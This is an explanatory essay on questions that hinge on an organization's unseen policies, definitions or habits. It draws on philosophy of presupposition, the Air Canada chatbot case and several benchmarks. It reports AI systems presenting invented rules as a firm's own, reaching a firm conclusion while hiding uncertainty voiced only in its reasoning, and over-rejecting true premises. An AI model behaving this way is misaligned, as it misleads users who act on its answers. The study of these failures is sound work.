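# Recognizing When a Question Depends on Local Documents or Conventions the Model Cannot See

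## What it means for a question to depend on local rules

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their own workplaces, for example when a report is due, what a spreadsheet column means, or who has to approve a purchase. Such a question is *locally dependent* when its correct answer depends on the rules, definitions or habits of a particular organization or group. A rough test is whether the correct answer could differ if employees of two different firms asked the question in the same words.

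Suppose an employee asks an assistant, "How long do I have to file an expense claim?" and it answers 30 days. The firm's policy, which the assistant cannot see, allows 10. Thirty days may be typical of firms in general, but an employee who trusts the reply and files on day 20 will miss the deadline. The reply is a *generic answer*, meaning that it gives what is common elsewhere without saying that the asker's own rule may differ.

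### What the model can read

A language model answers from what it retained from training and from the *visible material*. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it from public web pages, books and code. The visible material is the conversation so far, the instructions of the operator (the business that deploys the assistant), any attached files and any search results. An expense policy usually sits on an internal site behind a login, so it normally isn't in the training text. If nobody has added it to the visible material either, the model can only guess at the number 10.

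Training a model on private policies would not remove the difficulty. Even if a model had learned the expense rules of a thousand firms, a user could ask about expenses without naming a firm, and the rule might have changed since training ended. The model would still need something in the material it can see to show whose rule applies and which version.

Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026), in *ENTLORE*, tested how well models answer questions about a company without its documents. They wrote 907 questions based on 2,341 workplace documents and gave them to eight models. Given only the question, the models averaged 0.6% on facts stated in a single document and 0.0% on facts spread over several. With the right documents supplied, the averages rose to 87.4% and 93.8%. The researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones, so the scores without documents would have been low even if some of the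 original documents had leaked into the training data. The test therefore shows that general knowledge is almost no substitute for private facts that are missing from training, but not how often such facts are missing.

### Policies, definitions and habits

The expense claim depends on a document. This is the simplest kind of local dependence, because anyone with access to the policy can read the figure in it.

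Other questions depend on a definition. "How many active users did we have in March?" has no answer until somebody defines "active". *MEM-SQL* (2026) describes a system that turns plain questions into database queries, and one example in the system's instructions equates active users with users whose engagement time is above zero. A company might instead count only people who logged in twice, or who bought something. A model that can see the whole user table can still produce the wrong number, because the table does not contain the definition.

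*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 business questions that depend on internal metrics and reporting conventions. By the paper's count, 96.0% of them require knowledge beyond the wording of the question and the structure of the database. On a sample of 212 questions, human experts wrote a correct query for 33.5% when they had only the question and the database structure, and for 84.0% when they also had short notes giving the relevant business rules. Lack of skill cannot explain this gap, because the same experts did much better once they had the notes. In the same comparison, the notes raised the accuracy of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the since-superseded Sonnet 4.6, only from 6.1% to 20.3%, which suggests that missing information was one of several obstacles for it.

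Unwritten conventions are the hardest kind of local rule to deal with. A handbook might say that the head of sales approves discounts for old clients, while in practice everyone sends the request to one person in finance. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organizations, attributes most such silence to circumstances, such as people being too busy to write down what they know, and less often to deliberate concealment. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), everyday practice only partly mirrors management's regulations, so an assistant with every official document could still give an answer that no one in the organization follows.

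Dependence on local rules is easy to see in software projects, because tests show whether the code follows the convention. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had full access to a project's files and was asked to set up a document search engine. The project wrapped each user's query in a fixed template before converting it into numbers for matching. The stored texts needed the same template for the matching to work, but this wasn't documented in any file, and the agent left the template out. It also missed a second unwritten requirement, to register a component where other parts of the program could find it. Its code ran without error but failed every test, and its reasoning contained no sign that it had noticed anything missing.

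Zheng and colleagues found the same difficulty in office records. In one type of question, a report shows that an engineer worked on a module, and other documents show that the module is part of a project. Whether the engineer then counts as having worked on the project depends on company convention. Models with the right documents still fell short 30.4% of the time on questions where no document stated the needed relation. That figure includes ordinary reading mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the shortfalls caused by the missing convention.

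One question can involve all three kinds. For example, a firm's expense policy allows 10 days to submit a claim, but the firm may count only working days, and the finance team may routinely accept claims until the end of the month.

### Presupposition and common ground

The employee left out "at my firm, under the current policy". People often omit such qualifiers, and philosophers of language have worked out in some detail how listeners fill them in.

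The modern discussion of presupposition starts from the sentence "The king of France is wise". On Bertrand Russell's theory, the sentence is false because it asserts, among other things, that France has a king, and France has none. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence only implies that there is a king, in "a very special and odd sense" of implying (quoted in Cohen's 2008 lecture notes). On Strawson's view, a speaker who uses the sentence takes the king's existence for granted, and if there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the resulting definition, in which one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is true or false.

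A *presupposition* is something an utterance takes for granted, and it remains when the sentence becomes a question. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still presupposes that somebody stole them. "What are our three escalation levels?" presupposes that there are three, and the expense question presupposes that there is a time limit.

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from what sentences presuppose to what speakers presuppose. His *Common Ground* (2002) explains that speakers presuppose what they believe to be *common ground*. A proposition is common ground in a group when all members accept it for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing. It means treating something as true for some reason, perhaps only to keep the conversation moving.

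Speakers often presuppose things that were not common ground a moment earlier, and usually nothing goes wrong. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named the reason *accommodation*. If someone says something that requires a presupposition, and the presupposition is missing, it comes into existence at that moment, within limits and provided nobody objects. Stalnaker's example is Alice, who tells Bob that she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob has never heard of a sister. He accepts her existence without comment, and Stalnaker spells out why that is reasonable:

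1. Alice's remark makes it plain to both of them that she takes her having a sister to be shared information.
2. Both already assume that Alice knows whether she has a sister.
3. So Bob comes to believe it, and it is now shared information in fact.

The second step carries the weight. Bob can accept the sister silently because Alice is an authority on her own family.

Another reason the habit works well between colleagues is that the listener usually knows the facts too. A co-worker who hears the expense question knows which firm's policy it concerns and can answer "ten days". A co-worker who hears about "our three escalation levels" when there are four will object, as Lewis's proviso requires. If the co-worker doesn't object, that is some evidence that three is right.

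In the encyclopedia article *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) distinguishes the personal common ground that people build through joint experience from the communal common ground they share as members of a community, such as IBM employees. Clark observes that chatbots belong to no such community beyond that of English speakers. This looks too strong for professional knowledge, since current models easily handle the vocabulary of physicists or electrical engineers, but it holds for an employer's internal rules unless somebody supplies the documents.

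Accommodation also has limits. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice gestures toward a group and says "she is the senior senator from California", but Bob's view is blocked. Bob can tell that Alice has a particular woman in mind but not which one, so he has nothing definite to accept. An assistant that gets the expense question without the policy is in much the same position. It can accept that some time limit exists, but it still doesn't know the number. Answering "30 days" is like Bob settling on whichever woman looks most like a senator. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies the concept to a related failing, in which language models do not challenge harmful beliefs.

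### When the user trusts the answer: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Users also accommodate assistants. When a company's own assistant states a company rule, the user has good reason to treat it as an authority on the company's affairs, just as Bob treats Alice as an authority on hers.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents one such case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied well within that period. The airline refused because its bereavement page, which the chatbot's reply linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

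Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

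Unlike in the expense claim, the asker was a customer, and the rule was on a public page one click away. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, so the decision does not establish whether it was a language model or whether it had the policy available when it replied. But as in the 30-day answer, the chatbot presented a plausible airline rule as Air Canada's own when Air Canada had no such rule.

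### How these questions differ from their neighbours

Research on when a model should hold back an answer mostly concerns other sorts of question. The table sets them beside the expense claim.

| Type of question | Example | Is there a correct answer? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally dependent | How long do I have to file an expense claim? | Yes, inside the firm | The firm's policy |
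| Ambiguous | How far is Portland from Boston? | Yes, one for Oregon and one for Maine | Learning which Portland the asker means |
| False-premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | No, he won only one | Correcting the premise |
| Unanswerable | How many people will file expense claims on 1 March 2090? | Not one that anyone can know now | Nothing available today |
| Plain gap in public knowledge | Which company printed the 1931 Leeds telephone directory? | Yes, in public records | A web or library search |

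A question that depends on local rules is most similar to an ambiguous question. Both are *underspecified*, meaning that they leave out information needed to pick one correct answer, but they differ in whether the asker has that information. Someone who asks about Portland knows which Portland they mean and can say so if asked. An employee who asks about a filing deadline doesn't know it, so replying "What is your firm's deadline?" wouldn't help, although the employee may well be able to name the firm or paste in the policy.

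False-premise questions are different because the model can correct them. Einstein's second prize is a *false presupposition*, which a model can refute from public knowledge. The three escalation levels are an *unverifiable presupposition* because there may well be three, but the model can't check from the material it can see. "Correcting" the employee would be as unfounded as inventing names for the levels. Most existing tests of presuppositions use the false kind.

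Published classifications have no separate category for local dependence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 datasets covering, among other things, unknown answers, underspecification, false premises, subjective interpretations and outdated information. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists ambiguous or incomplete queries, queries beyond anyone's knowledge, and queries with insufficient context or conflicting knowledge. The expense claim question would fall under underspecification in the first list and insufficient context in the second. Neither label conveys that the question is deceptive because it looks complete and a plausible answer is always available.

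### What an assistant can do

An assistant has five options for handling the expense question, which place different burdens on the employee and the firm. It can answer directly, which gives the correct 10 days if the firm's rule is in the visible material and the generic 30 days if it isn't. It can use *retrieval*, which searches the firm's document store and adds the passages it finds to the visible material. It can ask the employee a *clarifying question*, such as which company this is or whether they have the policy at hand.

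It can also give a *conditional answer*, which states its assumption and what would change the answer. For example, it might say that 30 days is a common limit, but that the firm may set a shorter one and the expense policy will have the actual figure. Or it can *abstain*, declining to answer all or part of the question because it lacks the necessary information. Wen and colleagues use the word more broadly and count an expression of uncertainty as abstention, which would include some conditional answers. The distinction matters to the employee because a bare "I don't know your firm's limit" is honest but unhelpful, while from a conditional answer they learn that the deadline may be sooner than 30 days and which document to check.

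## Finding the local assumptions in a question

An assistant will search, ask or add a condition only if something prompts it to. The question about the expense claim reads the same whether the firm allows 10 days or 30, so the assistant has to work out for itself that the answer depends on the firm's rule. It can read the question for surface signs, then imagine another organization asking it in the same words, and finally list what the question presupposes. The first two steps are rules of thumb that nobody seems to have tested systematically. Researchers have studied presuppositions in much more depth, but mostly false ones, and their methods can do harm when an assistant applies them to a firm's private affairs.

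### Surface signs

The words "our" and "we" are the easiest signs to spot. Someone who asks about "our refund window" means a specific organization's window, and the assistant doesn't know which organization unless the visible material identifies it.

Definite phrases are easier to miss. An employee who asks "Where do I send the form?" treats one form as known to both sides, much as with "the senior senator from California" in Stalnaker's example. If no form appears in the conversation or the attached files, the employee is relying on knowledge that colleagues share and the assistant lacks. "The Thursday report" and "the usual approver" are similar.

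An abbreviation the model can't expand is an obvious warning, but one it can expand deserves nearly as much suspicion, because the same letters often have several meanings. For example, CRF stands for "case report form" in clinical research and can stand for "change request form" in an IT department.

Named frameworks are procedures or schemes with a proper name, such as a "Harbor review" (an invented example) that every project at a firm must pass. Firms often coin such names, and capitalization may be the only hint that the phrase refers to something specific.

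These signs are a reason to look more closely at a question, but they produce both false positives and false negatives. "What does the 404 error on our website mean?" contains "our", yet a 404 error on any website means that the server found no page at that address. The expense question contains none of the signs, but its answer depends entirely on the firm.

### The same words at another organization

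The more reliable step is to imagine employees of two different kinds of organization in the same country, say a hospital and a games studio, asking exactly the same question. The assistant then tries to write a different correct answer for each. If it can, it should also name what made the answers differ, because it will need to find that information in the visible material or get it from the user. Using the same country keeps the assistant from mistaking a difference in national law for a difference in company rules.

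| Question | Surface signs | Two possible correct answers | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the 404 error on our website mean? | "our" | The same at both: the server found no such page | Nothing |
| Who signs off the CRF? | "the", an abbreviation | Hospital: the doctor running the trial. Studio: the head of IT | What the letters stand for, and who has authority |
| How many active users did we lose? | "we" | Hospital: patients who closed their online accounts. Studio: players who stopped logging in | The data, and the meanings of "active" and "lose" |
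| How long are invoices kept? | None | Hospital: ten years. Studio: the legal minimum | Each organization's retention policy |

The invoice question shows why the comparison is useful. It doesn't say who is keeping the invoices, so it could come from a student of tax law or from a clerk about to empty a filing cabinet. The legal minimum fully answers the student's question, but the clerk also needs to know whether the firm has decided to keep invoices longer. A model that relies only on surface signs in the wording would give both of them just the legal minimum.

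Applied strictly, the comparison flags too many questions. Two firms could answer "How should I open an email to a customer?" differently because some have style guides, but an employee who writes "Hello" where the guide prefers "Dear" has lost very little. It helps to also ask whether the difference would change what the person does in a way that matters. It would for a clerk deciding when to shred invoices, because invoices shredded too early can't be recovered.

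### Familiar words with a local meaning

In the question "How many active users did we lose?", the assistant can infer from "we" that it needs the company's data. It also needs the company's definitions of "active" and "lose", but the wording gives no sign of this.

Suppose that in March 400 customers cancelled their subscriptions and another 1,100 stopped logging in without cancelling. The number of users lost is 400 if the firm counts only cancellations, 1,100 if it counts only those who stopped logging in, and 1,500 if it counts both. The firm's definitions also determine whether "headcount" includes contractors, whether "revenue" means money billed or money received, and whether "closed" means closed by the support agent or by the customer.

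Familiar words are the hardest case because nothing appears to be missing. An unfamiliar abbreviation can prompt a model to look it up, but "active" already has an ordinary meaning, so the model has no reason to search the company's glossary. The reader may not catch the mistake either, since an employee who reads "we lost 1,100 active users" will assume the figure uses the firm's own definition. The *EntSQL* experts scored low without the business notes, which shows that human expertise gives limited protection.

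The remedy is to apply the comparison to each important noun and verb as well as to the whole question. For the question about lost users, that means asking whether two competent firms could disagree about who is a user, who is active and what counts as losing a user.

Professional standards do not remove the difficulty. The international vocabulary for software engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, draws on 141 other standards and can list several numbered definitions under one term. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models could judge definitions from this vocabulary. They made a subtly wrong version of each of 4,618 correct definitions by deleting a qualifying phrase or replacing key words with closely related ones. For example, they removed the words that tie "hyperparameter" to neural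 networks. They then asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each definition was correct.

All five models caught the altered definitions far more reliably than they accepted the genuine ones. The researchers had expected near-perfect scores on the genuine definitions and trouble with the altered ones. Most of the models tended to search for objections and sometimes made them up, but Opus 4.6 often identified a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

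A model that rejects correct definitions from a published standard will probably also misjudge definitions that a firm wrote for itself, though Ejaz and colleagues did not test private glossaries. If a firm's handbook defines "defect" more narrowly than usual, the assistant should use the handbook's definition for that firm's questions and not mark it as an error.

### Listing and sorting presuppositions

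The last step is to write down what the question takes for granted and sort the items into true, false and unverifiable. One question can contain all three. Suppose an employee asks, "Which of our three escalation levels handles GDPR's 24-hour deadline for reporting a data breach?" GDPR is the European Union's data protection law. The question presupposes the following:

1. GDPR sets a deadline for reporting data breaches. This is true.
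2. The deadline is 24 hours. This is false, because the law gives an organization 72 hours to notify the regulator.
3. The firm has three escalation levels. The assistant can't verify this without the firm's documents.
4. One of those levels is responsible for breach reports. The assistant can't verify this either.

A good reply corrects the deadline without disputing the three levels. It should also acknowledge that 24 hours may be the firm's internal target, in which case the employee would be right to act within that time despite mistaking the source of the rule. The assistant can then say that it needs to see the escalation policy before it can name the level.

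When sorting presuppositions, an assistant can most easily confuse false ones with unverifiable ones. It should call a presupposition false when public knowledge contradicts it, not merely because public knowledge has no record of it. A missing record is stronger evidence against something the more likely it is that the thing, if real, would have been recorded.

A model's unfamiliarity with a framework is strong evidence against the framework being real if it would be a published theory, but very weak evidence if it would be one firm's internal procedure. Suppose the model starts out thinking the framework equally likely to be real or not, and would never have encountered a framework that doesn't exist. If a real published management theory would have perhaps a 95% chance of being known to the model, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the framework is real falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05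 + 1), or about 5%. For a real internal procedure, that chance might be only 2%, so the probability falls only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 1), or about 49%.

When an employee says "our Harbor review", the model should start out well above 50% confident that the procedure exists, because employees usually know whether their firm has a procedure by that name. If the model starts at 95%, its confidence should stay at about 95% even if it has no record of the review.

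An assistant that replies "There is no such thing as a Harbor review" has mistaken its own lack of information for evidence that the review doesn't exist. If it instead lists the review's four stages, it has treated the employee's confidence that the review exists as if it showed what the review involves. The employee will probably see at once that the denial is wrong but may well believe the invented stages.

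### Research on false presuppositions

Two datasets from 2023 are common starting points for work on questions with false assumptions. CREPE, by Xinyan Yu and colleagues, contains questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. (QA)², by Najoung Kim and colleagues, contains real search-engine queries. One query about where the Titanic was built includes the word "Southampton", though the ship was built in Belfast and only sailed from Southampton.

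Both datasets show that ordinary people ask such questions without trying to trick a machine. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026), which used both datasets in its experiments, reports that about a quarter of the questions in CREPE contain a false presupposition.

Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether this helps, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five queries of increasing insistence. The first was a neutral question, the second expressed a tentative belief, and the third treated the claim as settled. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with citations. A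 response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one, or stayed neutral on one that experts had rated as mixed.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article with citations. The tests ran in December 2025 on models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact rates are out of date. Most of the queries were also machine-written, and real users may be less pushy.

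Reasoning also made the models more decisive, and this matters more for local questions than the more prominent result. The models gave fewer neutral responses. On the mixed claims, where neutrality was correct, accuracy fell in four of the six models and ended between 4% and 18% in all of them. Experts have examined mixed claims and found them partly right, so they differ from unverifiable claims. But both call for a model to hold back from saying yes or no, and the reasoning models rarely did. Sathyanathan and colleagues point out that developers optimize these models to arrive at a single final answer.

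With reasoning on, models sometimes became more accurate on false claims but less accurate on true ones. The small model Qwen 3 8B went from 55% to 67% on false claims and from 77% to 70% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so the drop on true claims isn't inevitable.

### What weak checking does to ordinary questions

Wang and colleagues studied that exchange in a paper published in August 2026. They argue that researchers have mostly measured success on questions with false presuppositions and paid little attention to how the same methods affect ordinary questions.

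Besides CREPE and (QA)², the researchers used two other collections. Syn-QA² contains matched pairs of questions with true and false assumptions, built from a public database of facts. One of the false assumptions is that Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Cancer-Myth contains questions a patient or relative might ask, some of which rest on a common myth about cancer. The researchers tested four small open models and a larger commercial one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which has since been superseded.

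They compared simply asking the question with methods for catching false presuppositions. One method asks the model whether the question contains a false assumption and then has it respond accordingly. In another, which goes back to a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues, the model lists the presuppositions, checks each one, and writes an answer or a correction based on the results. Other methods changed the instructions, retrained the model or switched off some of its internal components.

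Gemini 3 Flash also graded every response, including its own, from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, a 5 meant a clear correction with a sound explanation. For an ordinary question, a 5 meant a direct answer with no needless doubt about the premise.

In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions. Simply asking the question gave the best results on ordinary questions but very poor results on false presuppositions, which the models seldom rejected. Asking first whether the question contained a false assumption improved results on false presuppositions but worsened them on ordinary questions.

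Which approach is better overall depends on how often people ask each kind of question. The researchers labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They then combined the two grades:

Expected score = 0.13 × (score on false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score on ordinary questions)

By this measure, simply asking was the best method, and checking first for a false assumption was the worst on all four collections. A method that loses one point on ordinary questions must gain 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 points, on the others to break even. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so a method can gain at most four points, and one that loses more than about 0.6 points on ordinary questions can't break even.

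With a sample of only 100, the true share could easily be 8% or 20%. If it were 25%, as in CREPE, a gain of only three points would offset each point lost. The weighting also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is doubtful in medicine, where accepting a myth can do more harm than questioning a fact.

To find the cause, the researchers skipped the listing stage. They gave the models correct lists of presuppositions from Cancer-Myth and Syn-QA² and asked only whether each presupposition was true or false. The table shows the models' accuracy in some of these tests.

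| Model and evidence supplied | Cancer-Myth, false items | Cancer-Myth, true items | Syn-QA², false items | Syn-QA², true items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% | 31% | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 97% | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% | 42% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all documents | 100% | 7% | 97% | 9% |

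A checker that labeled every item "false" would score 100% on the false items and 0% on the true ones. Qwen came close to that when given all the documents. The models rejected most items, so their high scores on the false ones are weak evidence that they recognized anything as false. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers often reject presuppositions they merely cannot confirm.

Giving Llama four relevant passages nearly doubled its accuracy on true items, but giving it the full set of documents made it less accurate than giving it none. Web search hardly changed Gemini's results. Letting Gemini reason for longer generally lowered its accuracy on true items, for example from 33% to 22% on Cancer-Myth without documents.

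Even with the best accuracy in the table, a checker would annoy users with mistaken objections. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one presupposition, and 130 of these are false. A checker with Gemini's accuracy on Syn-QA² with web search would correctly reject about 122 of the false ones and wrongly reject about 206 of the true ones, so more than six in ten of its objections would be mistaken. With Gemini's accuracy on Cancer-Myth, more than eight in ten would be mistaken.

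Stronger models may well check public facts more accurately than these did. That would reduce the trade-off for questions about the Titanic, but it wouldn't help with a firm's escalation levels, because a checker can't confirm something that appears in none of its sources.

### Why refuting misfires on private facts

The instructions in these experiments allowed the checker to answer only "true" or "false", with no option for "can't tell". This is a reasonable simplification for the Titanic, because the truth is on record. For "this firm has a Harbor review", either answer is a guess, and judging by the table, the guess would usually be "false". The staged method would then instruct the model to correct the employee's supposed mistake, so the model would tell someone who passed a Harbor review last week that no such review exists.

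The researchers didn't test private facts, so this is a prediction, but the study's design leaves little room for a better outcome. They labelled each WildChat question as containing a false presupposition or not, so a question about an internal procedure would have had to go into one of those two groups. The grading doesn't account for unverifiable presuppositions either. A reply that says a claim needs further verification earns 3 out of 5 whether the claim was true or false, even though that reply can be the best one available when the presupposition can't be verified.

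People's questions contain many private facts that nobody would dispute. In one Cancer-Myth question, the asker says their nephew has retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye. No public source could confirm this, but a sensible doctor would accept it and move on to the question. An assistant should likewise accept an employee's statement that the firm has three escalation levels, at least until a document contradicts it. As with the expense deadline, though, the assistant still wouldn't know what the levels are.

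A checker suited to workplaces would therefore need "cannot tell" as a third verdict. The assistant would correct false assumptions, say nothing about true ones, and look up or ask about those it cannot verify. It is unclear whether current models would use the third verdict sensibly, since the reasoning models rarely stayed neutral on mixed claims.

### BullshitBench and unknown frameworks

BullshitBench, a popular benchmark by Peter Gostev, tests something close to the case of the Harbor review. It measures whether models object to nonsensical questions or answer them. The second version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Its repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 13 techniques for producing the nonsense, including "plausible_nonexistent_framework".

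Another technique is to misapply a real mechanism. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* quotes a question about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, though "pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach.

Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade each response. A response gets 2 points (green) if it clearly rejects the premise, 1 (amber) if it raises a problem but still goes along with it, and 0 (red) if it treats the nonsense as valid. The score is the average across the judges.

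Arena, a company that runs a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of green responses ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. The best Qwen model reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. In the repository's update of 7 May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 had 34 green, 39 amber and 27 red responses. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores are better evidence of the spread between developers in early 2026 than of how the best systems perform now.

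Longer reasoning often failed to help and sometimes made things worse. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) describes GPT-5.4 briefly doubting a premise in its reasoning, then spending many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Gostev hypothesizes that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and much less for recognizing tasks they shouldn't attempt.

The benchmark mixes two kinds of nonsense questions that call for different replies when a model is checking for local dependence. Some would make no sense at any organization. One asks how much of the variation in a team's release frequency is due to its indentation style and how much to the average length of its variable names. No company handbook could make those sensible causes, so Claude Sonnet's reply, "You can't meaningfully measure this", is right wherever the question is asked.

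A question about a nonexistent framework is different, because the framework is only known to be absent from public knowledge. Within the test, the question's author made up the name, so the correct reply is that no such framework is known. If an employee asked the same question at a firm that had adopted a framework by that name, a flat denial would be wrong. Comparing organizations separates the two kinds of question, because the correct answer about the effect of indentation is the same at every firm, while the existence of a Harbor review can vary from firm to firm.

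A model with a high score, meaning many green responses, therefore seldom invents the contents of an unknown framework. The score doesn't show whether the model can recognize that a private framework might be real, because every framework in these questions is fictional and a model loses no points for denying that any of them exist.

The sharpest criticism of the benchmark concerns models that notice a problem and help anyway. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique named after the benchmark, examined 8,000 published responses and the instructions given to the judges. Under those instructions, a response that reads the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers scores zero. One legal question presented "Fiduciary Intensity" as something to measure in the paragraphs of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term" but that "we can define it", and built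 a scoring scheme. All three judges gave it zero, the same score as a response that had noticed nothing.

Ashita Orbis searched the red responses for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 of 3,242, or about 6%. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" raised the figure to about 25%. But those extra words appeared more often in red responses than in green ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had noticed anything, and the critique treats 6% as the defensible number. Moving those responses up to amber would raise Anthropic's average only from 1.352 to 1.364 and OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, so the flaw, though real, doesn't explain the gap between developers.

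In reply to the criticism, Gostev reasonably argues that a disclaimer followed by an answer is not the same as rejecting the premise, because the user still gets a worked-out response to a meaningless question. Ashita Orbis concedes that this is a strong argument, especially in medicine, where a patient could act on a treatment plan for a condition that doesn't exist.

The "Fiduciary Intensity" reply looks more mixed if the question comes from inside a firm. Calling the term non-standard was useful because it told the user that the meaning would have to come from somewhere other than the law. Gemini also didn't claim that the term means nothing, which it had no way to verify. But in the next clause it mistakenly made up a definition that the board might never have seen. A better reply would have kept the warning and asked whether the company has a policy that defines the term. That reply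 would probably not earn a green on BullshitBench, because it wouldn't clearly reject the premise.

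## Why models that notice missing information still answer

Gemini's reply about "Fiduciary Intensity" shows that recognizing missing information and acting on that recognition are separate steps. A model may never notice that an answer depends on a firm's own rule, or it may notice and still give a definite answer. Helping the model find the gap addresses the first failure, but the second requires giving it a reason to search, ask or hold back.

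Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026), in *X-SYNTH*, describe a case in which the model did notice that it was missing information. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a log of a salesperson's activity and asked it to propose business opportunities to record. One entry was an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. In its reasoning, the model marked "FZ" as unknown and considered whether it was a document type, a system or a step in a process, and it was also unsure what "PO" meant. It then reported no new opportunities to file. At this firm, FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for the record of a new opportunity, so the email was a request to file one.

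The model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its output, so a salesperson who read only the output would assume that it had understood the email and found nothing to file. This is only one example, and Raghavan and colleagues chose it to show the advantages of their own company's system. Their description of the task also doesn't mention an option to ask a question, so "nothing to file" may have been the closest the model could come to withholding an answer.

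### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured recognition and behavior on the same 1,000 questions, drawn from AmbigQA, a public collection based on real search queries. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The other 425 had one clear reading.

The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen in three settings. In the first, the models answered the questions. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, another model, GPT-5 nano, classified each response from the first setting as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The researchers ran the tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages.

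Eight of the ten models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly when asked to judge them, but they almost never raised the ambiguity when asked to answer. Their *ask rate*, the share of questions to which a model replies with a clarifying question, was between 0.2% and 4.9% on the ambiguous questions, and between 0% and 2.4% with the passages supplied.

The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%. But a passage about the 1982 film doesn't show which film the user meant. An assistant that finds one plausible expense policy could likewise stop checking whether it is the right one.

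The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the 60% to 80% suggests, because most also called many clear questions ambiguous. The table shows five of them, without passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
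| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Qwen 2.5 14B scored nearly 70% on the ambiguous questions but barely distinguished them from the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones, so ambiguity doesn't seem to have prompted it to ask. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly separated the two groups, by about 24 percentage points, but asked about very few of the ambiguous questions.

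A model could also give a correct label for a doubtful reason. The models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. Scope matters a great deal in workplace questions, where "our headcount" might mean that of a team, a subsidiary or the whole group.

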